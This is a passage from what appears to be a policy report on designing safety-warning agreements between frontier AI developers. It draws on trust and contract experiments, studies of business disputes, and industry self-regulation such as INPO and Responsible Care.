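| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
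| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond only slightly to the chance of another round, but by the fifteenth game, people cooperate four times as often when another round is likely as when it is unlikely. Frontier developers are beginners in one respect, because OpenAI has only one relationship with Anthropic and can't practise first. Their executives have dealt with competitors before, though, so the beginners' results probably understate how far ahead they think.

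Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when, in theory, they could. In the seventh game, an average of 14% cooperated when *d* was below the threshold for cooperation, and only 49% when it was above. One reason is that the threshold doesn't account for the loss from cooperating with a player who cheats. In one experiment, that loss was eight times the benefit of mutual cooperation, and very few people cooperated even though the chance of another round was 75%.

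Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter condition, called risk dominance. It asks whether cooperating pays for someone who thinks the other player is as likely to cheat every time as to cooperate until cheated. If *g* is the gain from cheating and *l* the loss from cooperating with a cheat, both divided by the benefit of mutual cooperation, the condition is:

*d ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l)*

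With the original payoffs for companies A and B, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0.5, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Even when an experiment met the stricter condition, only 56% cooperated in the seventh game. Cooperation became common only when the condition was met by a wide margin.

The stricter condition also implies that damages work better than fines. If a company that cheats alone must pay 1 to the other company, *g* falls to 0.5 and *l* to 0, which lowers the threshold to one third. Paying the same sum to a regulator would lower it only to one half.

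### Choosing whom to deal with

In a market people can also choose their partners. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) compared trading with and without a third party to enforce contracts. With enforcement, most people made public offers, traded once and didn't care with whom. Without it, they made most of their offers privately to a particular partner and shared the gains. Long-term relationships formed, and in the successful ones quality was high from the start.

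Brown and colleagues compare the market without enforcement to a collection of trading islands. This would be a drawback for sharing safety warnings, because OpenAI and Anthropic might keep each other well informed while a developer outside their relationship heard nothing.

These relationships survived competition for partners. For a 2004 working paper, *Competition and Relational Contracts*, the same researchers created a shortage of workers, so that anyone who lost a partner could easily find another. Informal agreements still produced high effort. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, but the participants were competing for partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be partners who compete with each other.

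Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, used a similar market to vary trust and enforcement separately. Their 629 participants, mainly students in Zurich, traded in groups of seven buyers and ten sellers, usually for 15 rounds. A buyer offered a price and asked for a quality from 1 to 9. The seller could then deliver any quality, but higher quality cost more to provide. Before trading, the researchers showed some buyers an earlier session in which sellers had rewarded high prices with high quality, and others a session in which sellers had not.

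| Rules | Average quality, trusting buyers | Average quality, distrustful buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers need not pay the promised price; nobody can recognise a past partner | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Buyers must pay the promised price; nobody can recognise a past partner | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Buyers must pay the promised price; partners keep the same identification number | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Under the first set of rules, buyers kept their price promises in only 11% to 13% of trades, sellers soon stopped believing them, and trust made no difference. Under the second, trusting buyers paid more and got better quality, but this advantage faded as they learned that paying high prices was unprofitable on average. Under the third, buyers could return to reliable sellers and avoid the others, and the advantage of trusting buyers lasted until the final rounds.

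So enforcement made trust more useful here, even though the contract made only the buyer's payment binding and didn't cover the quality buyers wanted. A Frontier Model Forum (FMF) member could benefit in the same way if a binding duty of secrecy encouraged it to send warnings that no contract required.

Brown and colleagues found that relationships did well without enforcement, while Bartling and colleagues found that promises broke down without it. The results probably differ because participants in Bartling and colleagues' weakest market couldn't recognise anyone they had dealt with before, so couldn't form relationships. Frontier developers always know who they are dealing with. Their voluntary sharing is closest to a fourth combination that Bartling and colleagues did not test, in which promises aren't binding but partners can recognise each other.

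Bartling and colleagues tested whether better records could make up for distrust. In five extra markets, distrustful buyers could see every seller's results, including those of sellers they had never hired. The researchers conclude that this information was enough to substitute for trust. A shared log of warnings might do the same for a newcomer to the FMF.

### When enforcement damages trust

A contract that is only sometimes enforced can encourage cheating. For *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) ran nine rounds of a contract game with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard. If the first player declined to make a contract, both got 50 cents. If the first player made one and the second honoured it, both got $1.50. If the second player broke it, chance decided whether it was enforced. If it was, the first player still got $1.50 and the second got $1.20. Otherwise, the first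 got 20 cents and the second got $2.50.

In the first three rounds, the chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session. The published data for players who changed partners every round give these totals:

| Chance of enforcement | Deals made | Deals honoured | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 of a possible 81 | 21 | 51% |
| 50% | 78 of a possible 84 | 25 | 32% |
| 90% | 42 of a possible 42 | 36 | 86% |

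The middle level of enforcement, 50%, produced the least trustworthy behaviour. A first player expected 85 cents even from a cheat, which was better than making no deal, so almost everyone made one without worrying about the partner. The second player expected $1.85 from cheating. At 10%, first players had to be careful, and they made so few deals that the share of all possible deals that ended well was about the same as at 50%. Every session had some enforcement.

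Bohnet and colleagues then lowered the chance of enforcement to 10% for everyone. Over the next six rounds, the share of deals honoured rose from 41% to 77%. They attribute this to people choosing partners carefully when enforcement is weak, which rewards honesty and gradually makes people more honest. In their statistical analysis, second players were more reliable the longer their group had played under weak enforcement.

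The raw numbers give this theory only mixed support. At Berkeley, second players honoured 31 of 38 deals in the later rounds when enforcement had been weak all along, but 11 of 34 when it had started at 50%. The difference went the other way at Harvard, where they honoured 36 of 55 deals when enforcement had always been weak and 28 of 32 when it had started at 50%. Each figure comes from a single session, so a few unusually honest or dishonest students could account for much of it.

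Keeping the same partner also seems to make a large difference. In a control session, eight pairs stayed together and started with a 50% chance of enforcement. Second players honoured 22 of the 23 deals in the first three rounds, compared with about a third among strangers. Nobody made a deal in the last round, when there were no future deals to protect. If developers expect to keep dealing with each other, an agreement with a 50% chance of enforcement is probably less dangerous for them than it was for the strangers.

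Contracts can also make it hard to tell whether a partner deserves trust. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 experiment in which Malhotra and Murnighan studied this. One person received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second person, which tripled it to $24. The second person could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. For the first two of four rounds, some participants had a partner who had agreed to a binding contract. The researchers then told them that the partner had rejected the contract.

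Everyone passed on the money while the contract was in place, but only about 40% did after it was withdrawn. Among participants who never had a contract, about 86% passed on the money at first, and their trust did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people with a contract credit it for their partner's good behaviour, so they learn little about the partner. However, rejecting a contract is itself suspicious, so the drop from 100% to 40% could reflect either effect or both. Trust might fall less if a contract simply expired.

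Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites both of these studies among a growing body of research in which enforcement backfires. Yet Bartling and colleagues found that a binding price helped. The difference may lie in whom the contract bound. The contract in Bartling and colleagues' study bound the buyer, who had to trust the seller, and left the seller free to show whether that trust was justified. Malhotra and Murnighan's contract bound the person being trusted, so good behaviour was not evidence that the person was trustworthy.

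This is an argument for the FMF's permissive wording. If a member reports a jailbreak that it was free to keep quiet, the others learn more about its intentions than they would if the agreement required the report. A duty to report might still be worth having, since a member that reports reluctantly is more useful than one that stays silent.

### How contract terms shape grievances

People may also use a contract to decide whether someone has treated them fairly. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested this with 328 students in Zurich. In each round a buyer chose a type of contract, and two sellers competed for it in an auction. A rigid contract fixed the price. A flexible contract fixed only a minimum, and the buyer later chose a price between that minimum and 140.

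Both sides then learned the seller's cost, which had an 80% chance of being low. If it was high, a rigid contract couldn't cover it, so no trade took place. After seeing the price, the seller could deliver normal quality or spend an extra 5 to make the product worse, a change that cost the buyer 40. A seller interested only in money would always deliver normal quality.

Auctions set the fixed price in rigid contracts and the minimum price in flexible ones, and both averaged about 40. When costs were low, buyers paid an average of 51 under flexible contracts, more than under rigid ones. Yet sellers often retaliated with poor quality under flexible contracts and almost never under rigid ones. Fehr and colleagues explain that flexible contracts let sellers hope for a high price, so they resented a moderate one. Retaliation declined when the researchers lowered the maximum price to 95. In the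 main experiment, rigid contracts were more profitable for buyers even though they ruled out trade when costs were high.

An agreement to report flaws "promptly" is in some ways like a flexible contract. If developer A takes a week, it may think it has been quick, while developer B had hoped for a day. B then has a grievance even though A has arguably complied. A 72-hour deadline would give B less to resent, but it would work very badly for a flaw that takes ten days to understand.

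The sellers retaliated by lowering quality, which the contract didn't cover. Developers in a dispute over a deadline might similarly give vaguer warnings or reply more slowly, and an outsider who looked only for a formal complaint would miss the dispute.

Precise terms did not always prevent grievances, however. In another version, a random device set the terms, using the distribution of prices from the earlier auctions, and sellers retaliated under rigid contracts too. They had apparently accepted low prices in the auctions because competition had set them. No auction sets the terms of a safety agreement. A developer that joined the FMF late would have to accept rules its competitors had written, and it might resent a clear rule as much as a vague one.

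In a follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, the same researchers allowed informal agreements and later renegotiation and still found the basic effect. That makes the finding more relevant to companies, which routinely do both.

### Promises without penalties

Nobody can enforce the White House Accord and similar pledges, but they may still help, because people cooperate much more when they can talk. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't.

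Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging for an industry with five or six leading developers.

These effects are large even compared with those of incentives. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 estimates, found an effect of 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ. But *Institutions and cooperation*, which covers six decades of research, also found that sanctions and communication increased cooperation more than the other features it examined.

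Talking helps partly because it lets people judge each other. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes about 74% of this increase to participants judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. The published version also treats the commitment created by promises as important, though not as the largest part of the effect.

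This may explain why buyers in Bartling and colleagues' weakest market broke nearly nine in ten promises. They made their promises to strangers they couldn't recognise later, by entering a number on a computer. A company that signs a pledge drafted by someone else is in a better position because its rivals know its name, but they can't learn much about its intentions from its signature.

The Accord's promise of regular meetings could therefore do more for cooperation between the companies than its wording on audits, depending on who attends. Students meeting for the first time have a lot to learn about each other, whereas Altman and Amodei had already formed firm opinions by the time of the Pentagon dispute. Regular meetings between their security staff might be more useful. Antitrust lawyers would want to limit what those staff discuss, and might prefer written messages because they leave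 less room for free conversation, which also makes them less effective.

### From students to companies

Participants in the contract game at Berkeley and Harvard earned about $15 on average, and those in the two Zurich contract experiments earned about 48 and 59 Swiss francs. A developer that exploits a rival's secret might gain billions. Behavior might change little if every payoff grew by the same factor, but the temptation to cheat could grow relative to the value of cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated less as this temptation rose, so developers close to a decisive lead may well behave worse than the students in these experiments.

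Companies also make decisions differently from the students in these experiments, who could cheat by pressing a button. A company that wanted to hide a flaw might need the cooperation of engineers, managers and lawyers, any of whom could object or leak it. But honesty can also be harder for a company than for a student, because its staff may need the legal department's permission to disclose a flaw.

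Some of the psychological effects may be weaker when lawyers handle the contract. A student may see a partner's request for a binding contract as distrust, but companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements with suppliers they like. A rival's refusal to sign one would probably alarm them more than a request to sign. In the contract game at Berkeley and Harvard, every breach also led automatically to a simulated trial, while a real company may decide not to sue.

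Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, which linked unsafe choices to the fear of falling behind, is closer in subject to the developers' situation. But no ethical experiment can expose its participants to a real catastrophe. In a trading experiment, two people who fail to cooperate earn less money, and nobody else is harmed.

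## What studies of real firms found about contracts in disputes

Companies often don't turn to the contract when they disagree, even though they have more money at stake than students do and can hire lawyers. The contents of a contract do still seem to affect how a dispute goes. Nearly all of the research is about buyers and suppliers, who need each other's business in a way that rival AI developers do not.

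### What Wisconsin manufacturers did with their contracts

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) drew on interviews with 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery.

Legally, a manufacturer that orders 1,000 parts and then cancels has broken its contract and owes the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel if they paid only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept such cancellations. Even when a contract specified what would happen after a late delivery, firms often negotiated a solution as if they had never signed it. One purchasing agent said "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you hope to do business again.

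Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial. Some firms had no contract to invoke. A packaging manufacturer checked its orders from several days in each of four years and found that in 60% to 75% of them, it and the customer had neither agreed on terms nor formed a binding contract. Buyers and sellers commonly sent each other forms with conflicting terms printed on the back, and hardly anyone read those terms.

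Firms could do this because they had other ways to make each other perform. A supplier that delivered late might lose the next order, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. Some salespeople and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for 25 years. A lawsuit usually ended the relationship, kept engineers and executives from their work, and might not bring in much money. Some managers disliked even a detailed contract, because they expected a partner who had one to do only what it required.

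Some of this probably applies to AI developers, whose security staff may well know each other. But Macaulay's manufacturers could test parts on arrival and order from two suppliers in case one failed, whereas a developer can't inspect a warning it never received. Macaulay found that firms planned more carefully when a default could do great harm, as when an airline buys aircraft, or when the work was long and complex. Both conditions fit a safety agreement, so even on Macaulay's account, developers have more reason than most companies to put their terms in writing.

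Firms also went to court when they had no relationship left to protect. Macaulay thought the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts were those brought by dealers whose manufacturers had cancelled their franchises. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits this pattern, since he had left the company and started a competitor before he sued.

Macaulay added that a firm's legal position can influence a negotiation even if nobody mentions it, because demanding a right is different from begging for a favour. If two developers settle a dispute without citing their agreement, it may still have strengthened one side's bargaining position. This complicates the test for whether an agreement governs a dispute.

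Bozovic and Hadfield later compared another small group of firms with Macaulay's. These firms also enforced their agreements informally, but they wrote customised contracts, consulted them when problems arose, took legal advice about them and often amended them. They used the contract to work out what they owed each other and relied on the relationship to enforce it. A developer that cited a 72-hour deadline by telephone, with no intention of suing, would be doing the same.

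### Merchants with their own courts

Lisa Bernstein, a legal scholar, studied two trades that replaced the public courts with their own. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the diamond dealers of New York, who often sealed a sale with a handshake and a few words. Members of their club had to bring disputes to the club's arbitrators. If a dealer ignored a ruling, the club could suspend or expel them and inform diamond exchanges elsewhere.

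Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes a more formal system. Merchants and mills traded under detailed written rules, and tribunals run by their trade associations applied those rules. A firm that refused to pay a tribunal's award risked expulsion, and the rest of the trade would hear about it.

In both trades, private rules and reputation worked together. Arbitrators decided who was in the wrong, and the loser paid to avoid being shut out of the trade. There are so few frontier developers that news of a breach could spread just as quickly, but they have much less power to exclude each other. An expelled diamond dealer lost access to diamond buyers and sellers. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would stop receiving the forum's warnings but keep its customers, engineers and computing power.

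### The files of 102 disputes

The closest evidence on how a contract affects a dispute comes from a mid-sized law firm in Western Europe. In *Shadow of the contract*, Lumineau and Malhotra (2011) analysed 102 disputes the firm handled between 1991 and 2005, using more than 150,000 pages of documents. All were between companies in a vertical relationship, such as a manufacturer and its distributor. The researchers had the contracts and every message the two sides exchanged, including those sent before they hired lawyers.

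In one case, a German automotive company hired a French IT company in May 2002 to develop software for €320,000. In October the German company complained of missed deadlines. The French company asked for more flexibility, and the German company reminded it of its obligations under the contract. In November the French company admitted it couldn't meet them, but later that month it said its customer had never properly defined what it needed. It then proposed redefining the agreement. The German company ended the contract in January and went to court in February, and a Paris court decided the case in June. The French company's legal costs came to €14,720.

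Lumineau and Malhotra measured how detailed each contract was by counting how many of eight standard provisions it contained, such as those on regular reports, audits, confidentiality, termination and arbitration. The average contract had 4.4. They then coded 2,293 messages, counting a failure to reply as a message. They called a message rights-based if the sender argued about who was in the right, for example by accusing the other side of a breach, and interest-based if the sender looked for a solution that would suit both sides. A message could be both or neither.

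Each additional provision was associated with an increase of 5 percentage points in the share of rights-based messages, as Lumineau and Malhotra had expected. They had also expected the share of interest-based messages to fall, but it rose by 13 points. They suggest that companies that spend longer on drafting learn each other's interests and set up ways to resolve disagreements.

The type of provision also mattered. Two of the eight provisions help the companies coordinate: regular written reports and prompt written notice of any departure from the agreement. Among equally detailed contracts, a 10-point higher share of coordination provisions was associated with an almost 8-point higher share of interest-based messages. Additional detail also encouraged such messages more when the contract emphasised coordination.

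Disputes under more detailed contracts cost less, with legal fees about a third lower for each additional provision. Fees were also about 16% higher for every 10-point increase in the share of rights-based messages, and about 23% lower for every 10-point increase in the share of interest-based ones. (These percentages assume base-10 logarithms, which fit the range of fees in the data.) The analysis controlled for whether the dispute ended in court. Once Lumineau and Malhotra also controlled for the tone of the messages, the link between contract detail and fees was no longer significant, which suggests that contracts reduced costs by changing how companies argued.

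However, an easy dispute would produce both friendly messages and low legal fees, so the benefit of a constructive tone may be smaller than these figures suggest. The figures also exclude the other side's legal fees and the time that managers lost.

Interest-based messages were associated with larger savings when one company had much more revenue than the other. If the same holds for AI developers, a small company in a dispute with Google would have particular reason to look for a solution that suits both companies.

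### Clauses that control and clauses that coordinate

Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, used the same disputes to study whether companies still trusted each other afterwards. They divided the contract provisions by purpose. Control clauses protect a company against a partner that might behave badly. The researchers counted four of these, which covered marking information as confidential, forbidding its use after the agreement ends, termination, and lawsuits. Coordination clauses help well-meaning partners avoid misunderstandings. Here the researchers counted the same two as before, regular reports and prompt notice. They left out audits and arbitration after legal experts questioned which group these belonged in.

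Malhotra and Lumineau also distinguished two kinds of trust. A company can trust that its partner is honest and wishes it well (goodwill), or that its partner can do what it promised (competence). They measured each kind by the share of messages that expressed it during the dispute. They also looked for signs that the companies intended to continue their relationship, and found them in 29 of the 102 cases.

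| | One more control clause | One more coordination clause |
|---|---|---|
| Messages expressing trust in goodwill | 5 points fewer | No clear difference |
| Messages expressing trust in competence | 6 points more | 17 points more |
| Chance of intending to continue, starting from 28% | About 12% | About 58% |

The last row converts the study's statistical estimates into percentages for a relationship with an average chance of continuing. The sample is small, so the 95% ranges are wide, at about 5% to 22% for a control clause and about 39% to 75% for a coordination clause. The gap between the two ranges is still large.

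Control clauses seem to have discouraged companies from continuing to work together mainly because the clauses were associated with less trust in goodwill. This fits the laboratory finding that a binding contract can crowd out trust. Coordination clauses seem to have helped because they were associated with more trust in competence. For example, a customer that has received regular reports from a supplier can see why a delivery is late and is less likely to blame incompetence. But messages in a dispute are partly tactical, so they may not show real trust. A manager who praises a supplier's engineers may only want them to work faster. The researchers also did not check whether the companies that intended to continue actually did.

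The distinction raises a concern about the FMF's agreement, because the study counts confidentiality as control, and the protections that the FMF has described publicly are mostly confidentiality rules. It has not mentioned a deadline for notice or a schedule of reports. Dropping the confidentiality rules would be a mistake, however, since few developers would share a serious flaw without them. The study also counted confidentiality together with provisions on lawsuits and termination, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. It would be better to add coordination clauses to the agreement. Lumineau (2017), a theoretical article on how contracts affect trust and distrust, likewise treats the choice of governance as a set of trade-offs.

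### Whether contracts and trust go together

In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) used survey data to argue that companies need both contracts and trust. Contracts make expectations and procedures clear, but they can't cover everything, so partners also depend on trust and on habits such as sharing information. Many scholars had previously thought that one replaced the other, so that partners who trusted each other had little need of a detailed contract.

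Zenger's university, WashU, publicised the study under the title *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. That title is too strong, because a survey can't easily establish whether the contracts or the trust came first. Managers who already trust a supplier may find it easier to negotiate a detailed contract with it.

In 2015, researchers pooled 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations and found that contracts were associated with more trust and stronger norms of cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms write contracts mainly where they lack trust. But adding more of both may not always help. In 119 South Korean collaborations on new products, good relationships improved results more than contracts did, and the gains in satisfaction were smaller when companies used both at once.

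A long relationship does not guarantee trust either. Lumineau and Oxley (2012), in *Litigation and Private Dispute Resolution in Vertical Exchange Relationships*, examined when companies in a dispute sued and when they settled privately. Companies that had not developed norms of cooperation were more likely to end up in court the longer they had dealt with each other. Expecting to do business together in future made companies more willing to settle, as game theory predicts. In 17 of the 102 disputes that Malhotra and Lumineau studied, the companies had good memories of earlier dealings, and in 13 they had bad ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with each other for years, but those years include both the mutual evaluation and the quarrel over the Pentagon.

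There is much less evidence on direct competitors, and it is less encouraging. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) found that joint ventures between direct competitors were more likely to fail. A joint venture is a shared business with its own staff and revenue, so its partners have more to fight over than companies that only exchange warnings, but also more reason to make the arrangement work.

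Research on alliances in general suggests that the effects of contracts and trust also depend on uncertainty. Across more than 15,000 alliances in 82 samples, contracts worked best when partners' behaviour was fairly predictable but their environment was unpredictable. Contracts harmed performance when both were very uncertain, or when neither was. Trust helped most when a partner's behaviour was hard to predict but the environment was stable.

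The environment in frontier AI is extremely uncertain. It is debatable how predictable the developers are, but companies that rewrite their safety policies every year or so are not very predictable. If both the environment and the developers' behavior are highly uncertain, contracts may do harm and trust will be less useful than it could be. Developers can do little about the pace of the technology, but they can make their own behavior easier to predict, for example by admitting embedded evaluators or reporting on a fixed schedule.

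### Firms choose their contracts

The main weakness of this research is that nobody assigned the contracts at random. A company that expects trouble may insist on strict terms, so those terms may reflect existing distrust. Its partner would then look less trustworthy in the dispute files, and researchers could wrongly attribute this to the control clauses. They may also overestimate the benefit of coordination clauses, because a well-run company is more likely both to think of regular reports and to impress its partner with its competence.

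Companies adapt their contracts to circumstances. Lumineau and Malhotra found more detailed contracts where the work was technically complicated, where the companies had made investments useful only for that relationship, and where the agreement had a fixed end. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) pooled 167 articles on 38,183 relationships in 35 countries and found that national culture affects how companies adjust their governance to the risks of a deal.

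Lumineau and Malhotra tried to deal with this by predicting each contract's level of detail from the features of the deal and testing how the predicted detail related to the dispute. That works only if those features don't affect the dispute in some other way. Technical complexity probably does, because complicated software gives people more to disagree about. They also ran simpler tests that controlled for these features, and the results held.

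Malhotra and Lumineau also pointed out that about 95% of the clauses were in the contracts from the start, before any dispute. They repeated their analysis without the third of cases in which the companies had dealt with each other before, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that old grudges explain the findings. First impressions could still explain them, since a manager who distrusts a new supplier at the first meeting can ask for a strict contract.

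Another limitation is that the researchers saw only disputes serious enough for a company to hire lawyers. If a clause usually keeps disputes from getting that far, few of its successes will appear in a law firm's files. In both studies, the researchers acknowledge that the best contract for preventing a conflict may not be the best one for resolving it. For example, a strict penalty might deter a hundred late warnings but embitter the one dispute that still occurs, and these data would include only that dispute.

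The studies are therefore best read as evidence about what tends to happen once a dispute has begun. The results on tone, cost and trust come from the same 102 disputes, so the studies are also less independent than their number suggests.

### What this means for a late warning

In the invented case where company A warns company B about a jailbreak three weeks late, the two could have signed a penalty clause under which A owes B a fixed sum for each day of delay. They could also have written a coordination clause under which each company names a contact and a deputy. A company that confirms a jailbreak on its own model would send the other a short standard-form notice within 72 hours, even if it doesn't know whether other models are affected. If the contact doesn't reply within a day, the notice would go to the head of security, and a day later to an executive.

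How much each clause would help depends on why A was late:

| Reason for the delay | Coordination clause | Penalty clause |
|---|---|---|
| A's engineer doesn't know whom to tell | Supplies a name and a deputy | Gives A a reason to find out |
| A doesn't know that B's model is affected | Requires notice anyway | Invites an argument about when A knew |
| A's lawyers are still reviewing the message | Lets them approve the form in advance | May hurry them, or make them more cautious |
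| A wants B to suffer | Does little, though B may notice the silence | Makes silence more expensive if B can prove it |

In the first three situations, A is slow or confused but not hostile, and a coordination clause addresses the cause directly. OpenAI's missed warning in May 2026 was of this kind. A penalty could hardly have made leaders report sooner when they didn't realise they had anything to report. If a clause had listed unauthorised internet access as an event requiring notice, the team that noticed it might have reported it without waiting for anyone to judge how serious it was.

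Supporters of penalties could plausibly answer that the threat of a large payment would have given OpenAI a reason to improve its internal reporting long before May. But a penalty can also discourage a company from investigating closely, because it can't be late in reporting something it never confirmed.

The clauses would also lead to different conversations afterwards. With a penalty clause, A's first message to B is evidence of how much A owes, so A's lawyers will want to control what it says about dates. With the coordination clause, B can ask which step failed. If A's contact had left the company and nobody had replaced her, B would have reason to doubt A's competence but not its intentions, and the two companies could correct the list of contacts. This extrapolates from Malhotra and Lumineau's results, since their coordination clauses covered only reports and notices, without named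 contacts or escalation steps.

A coordination clause is of little use against a company that deliberately conceals a flaw, so the developers could sign one alongside a clause that penalizes only deliberate concealment. A would owe no penalty if an engineer reported a flaw a week late, so it would have no reason to discourage such reports. B would still need access to A's records, probably through someone independent, to prove that the concealment was deliberate.

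## How rivals in other industries made safety agreements hold

A clause against deliberate concealment is useful only if someone independent can look at a company's records. American nuclear utilities have let inspectors from their own industry body into their power stations since the early 1980s. Chemical manufacturers, airlines and computer network operators have also tried to cooperate on safety, some much more successfully than others, and they have done so long enough for researchers to study the results.

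### Inspections by colleagues at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Before the accident, according to Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they united against the unsafe utilities among them, which Rees calls a "mutual internal threat".

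A member of INPO pays according to how many reactors it owns, opens its plants to inspection and responds to each report with a plan to fix the problems. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the inspections because it wanted oil companies to create something similar. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they inspected.

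INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them everyone's grades. About 40% of plants got a 1, and most of the others got a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

A bad grade also cost a utility money, because the insurance company that the utilities jointly owned charged lower premiums for plants with better grades. The insurer also required each utility to stay in INPO or show that it had arranged equally good oversight. No utility had ever left. INPO had little need to sue anyone, since a utility that left risked losing the insurance on its reactors.

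INPO's hardest known dispute was with Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on duty. INPO found the company's response inadequate, scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

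By the test used for AI developers, INPO's arrangement governed this dispute, because INPO appealed to the industry's standards, the outcome changed, and the people responsible faced consequences. But peer pressure had failed for years before the government closed the plant.

The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure because every utility belonged to it and the NRC was regulating the same plants. Despite this oversight, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster in 2002, and later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented the incident by following their own procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether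 an industry-funded body can be impartial.

INPO does not publish its grades. In 1985 an industry-commissioned review recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention, but the utilities refused. INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff talk more freely in private, but without published grades outsiders must rely on the NRC to notice if inspectors go easy on a colleague.

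### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident damaged all their reputations. In October 1989 the members of the main US chemical trade association ratified Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

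The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no performance targets. One required them to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves once a year and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but never had.

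King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less as a result. They used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by the difference:

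*Relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions*

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than expected for its size and products. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry. As members, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed any benefit from membership. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

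Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme also covered more than emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001. Its own data, for 1995 to 2010, showed no such advantage.

The association tried to make its checks stricter. In 1996 it began having people from other chemical companies review each member's management. Two years later, campaigners telephoned members' plants to ask for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

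Many critics of self-regulation had asked for independent certification, but its measured effect was disappointing. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

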